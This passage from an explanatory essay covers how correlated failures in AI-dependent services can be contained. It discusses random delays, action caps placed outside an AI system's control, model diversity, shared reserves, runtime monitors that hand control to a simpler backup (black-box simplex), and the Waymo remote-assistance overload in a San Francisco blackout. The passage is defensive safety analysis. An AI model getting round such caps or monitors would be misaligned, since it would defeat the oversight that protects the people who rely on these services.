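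Random delays spread out actions that would otherwise happen in the same minute. British rules require new home chargers for electric cars to wait a random time, by default up to ten minutes, before they start charging. If a million 7-kilowatt chargers responded to a cheap night rate at the same moment, demand would jump by 7 gigawatts. With the delays, it would rise by about 0.7 gigawatts a minute, which gives power stations time to respond. The delays don't reduce total demand, so they would not help an emergency line whose limit applies to a whole day. They are also unsuitable when waiting is harmful, as it was for the driverless taxis at San Francisco's dark junctions.

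A limit on simultaneous actions gives a bound that needs no assumption about correlation. If the AI system that staffs the line may message at most 9,000 residents a day, its messages can prompt at most 9,000 people to call, even if everyone obeys. That leaves 1,000 places for ordinary variation. The limit has to be outside the system's control, and it doesn't protect against shocks from other sources. Limiting the residents' own calls would also protect the line, but some people with real emergencies would get no answer.

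Using diverse models does not reduce the expected amount of bad advice. If each assistant is wrong on one day in 1,000, unnecessary calls average 12 a day whether residents all use one assistant or divide equally among three. But with three, the line fails only if all of them are wrong on the same day. The probability of that is at most one in 1,000 whatever the correlation, which is the same limit as for a single assistant. Establishing a lower limit requires evidence about how the models fail together.

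The available evidence supports a modest benefit. Mixing model families made errors less correlated in Begin and colleagues' prediction markets, and voting removed most failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The errors did not become independent in either case.

Spare capacity makes a shock harmless without making it rarer. A line built for blackout days, with slightly more than 300,000 places, would be 97% idle on ordinary days. Cities can share the cost. Suppose 100 cities each have a blackout on one day in 1,000 and jointly maintain one reserve large enough for a single city. If the blackouts are independent, a given city needs the reserve and finds it already in use on about one day in 10,600. Its risk therefore falls by a factor of more than ten, at a hundredth of the cost of separate reserves. If all the cities depend on the same power grid, the reserve will usually be too small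 when they need it.

Other measures remove people's reason to act together, as deposit insurance does in a pure bank panic.

### A fallback that everyone needs at once

Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend checking the world model while the system runs. A monitor compares observations with the model's predictions, and if they disagree, a simpler and more trustworthy backup takes over. Switching the system off may not be enough, because a self-driving car, for example, still needs something to steer it to a safe stop.

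Ammann describes a version called the black-box simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller operates the system and a backup can take over. At each step, the verifier only has to prove that the backup could still return the system to safety, not that the advanced controller will always behave safely. If the advanced controller's next two steps would lead to a state from which the backup could not recover, the backup takes over first. The proof therefore only has to cover a short period ahead. Ammann does not report how often the design fails in practice.

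The guarantee holds only if the world model is right, so a monitor is useful for when the model is wrong. Suppose the model is wrong on one day in 1,000, and on such days the monitor or the backup fails 1% of the time. Harm from a wrong model then occurs on at most one day in 100,000. Multiplying these rates does not require independence, because the 1% is the failure rate *on days when the model is wrong*. Tests on ordinary days cannot establish that rate.

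A shock to the emergency line is easy to detect, since calls rise from about seven a minute on average to more than 200 a minute on a blackout day. Recovering is much harder, because the backup plan needs capacity for hundreds of thousands of extra callers within hours.

Waymo's cars could stop and ask a remote worker for help, which was a safe fallback for one car, but in the San Francisco blackout too many cars needed it at once. For such a fallback to be reliable however correlated the cars' requests are, a developer has to provide enough remote workers for every car to ask at once, or give each car a way to reach safety without help.
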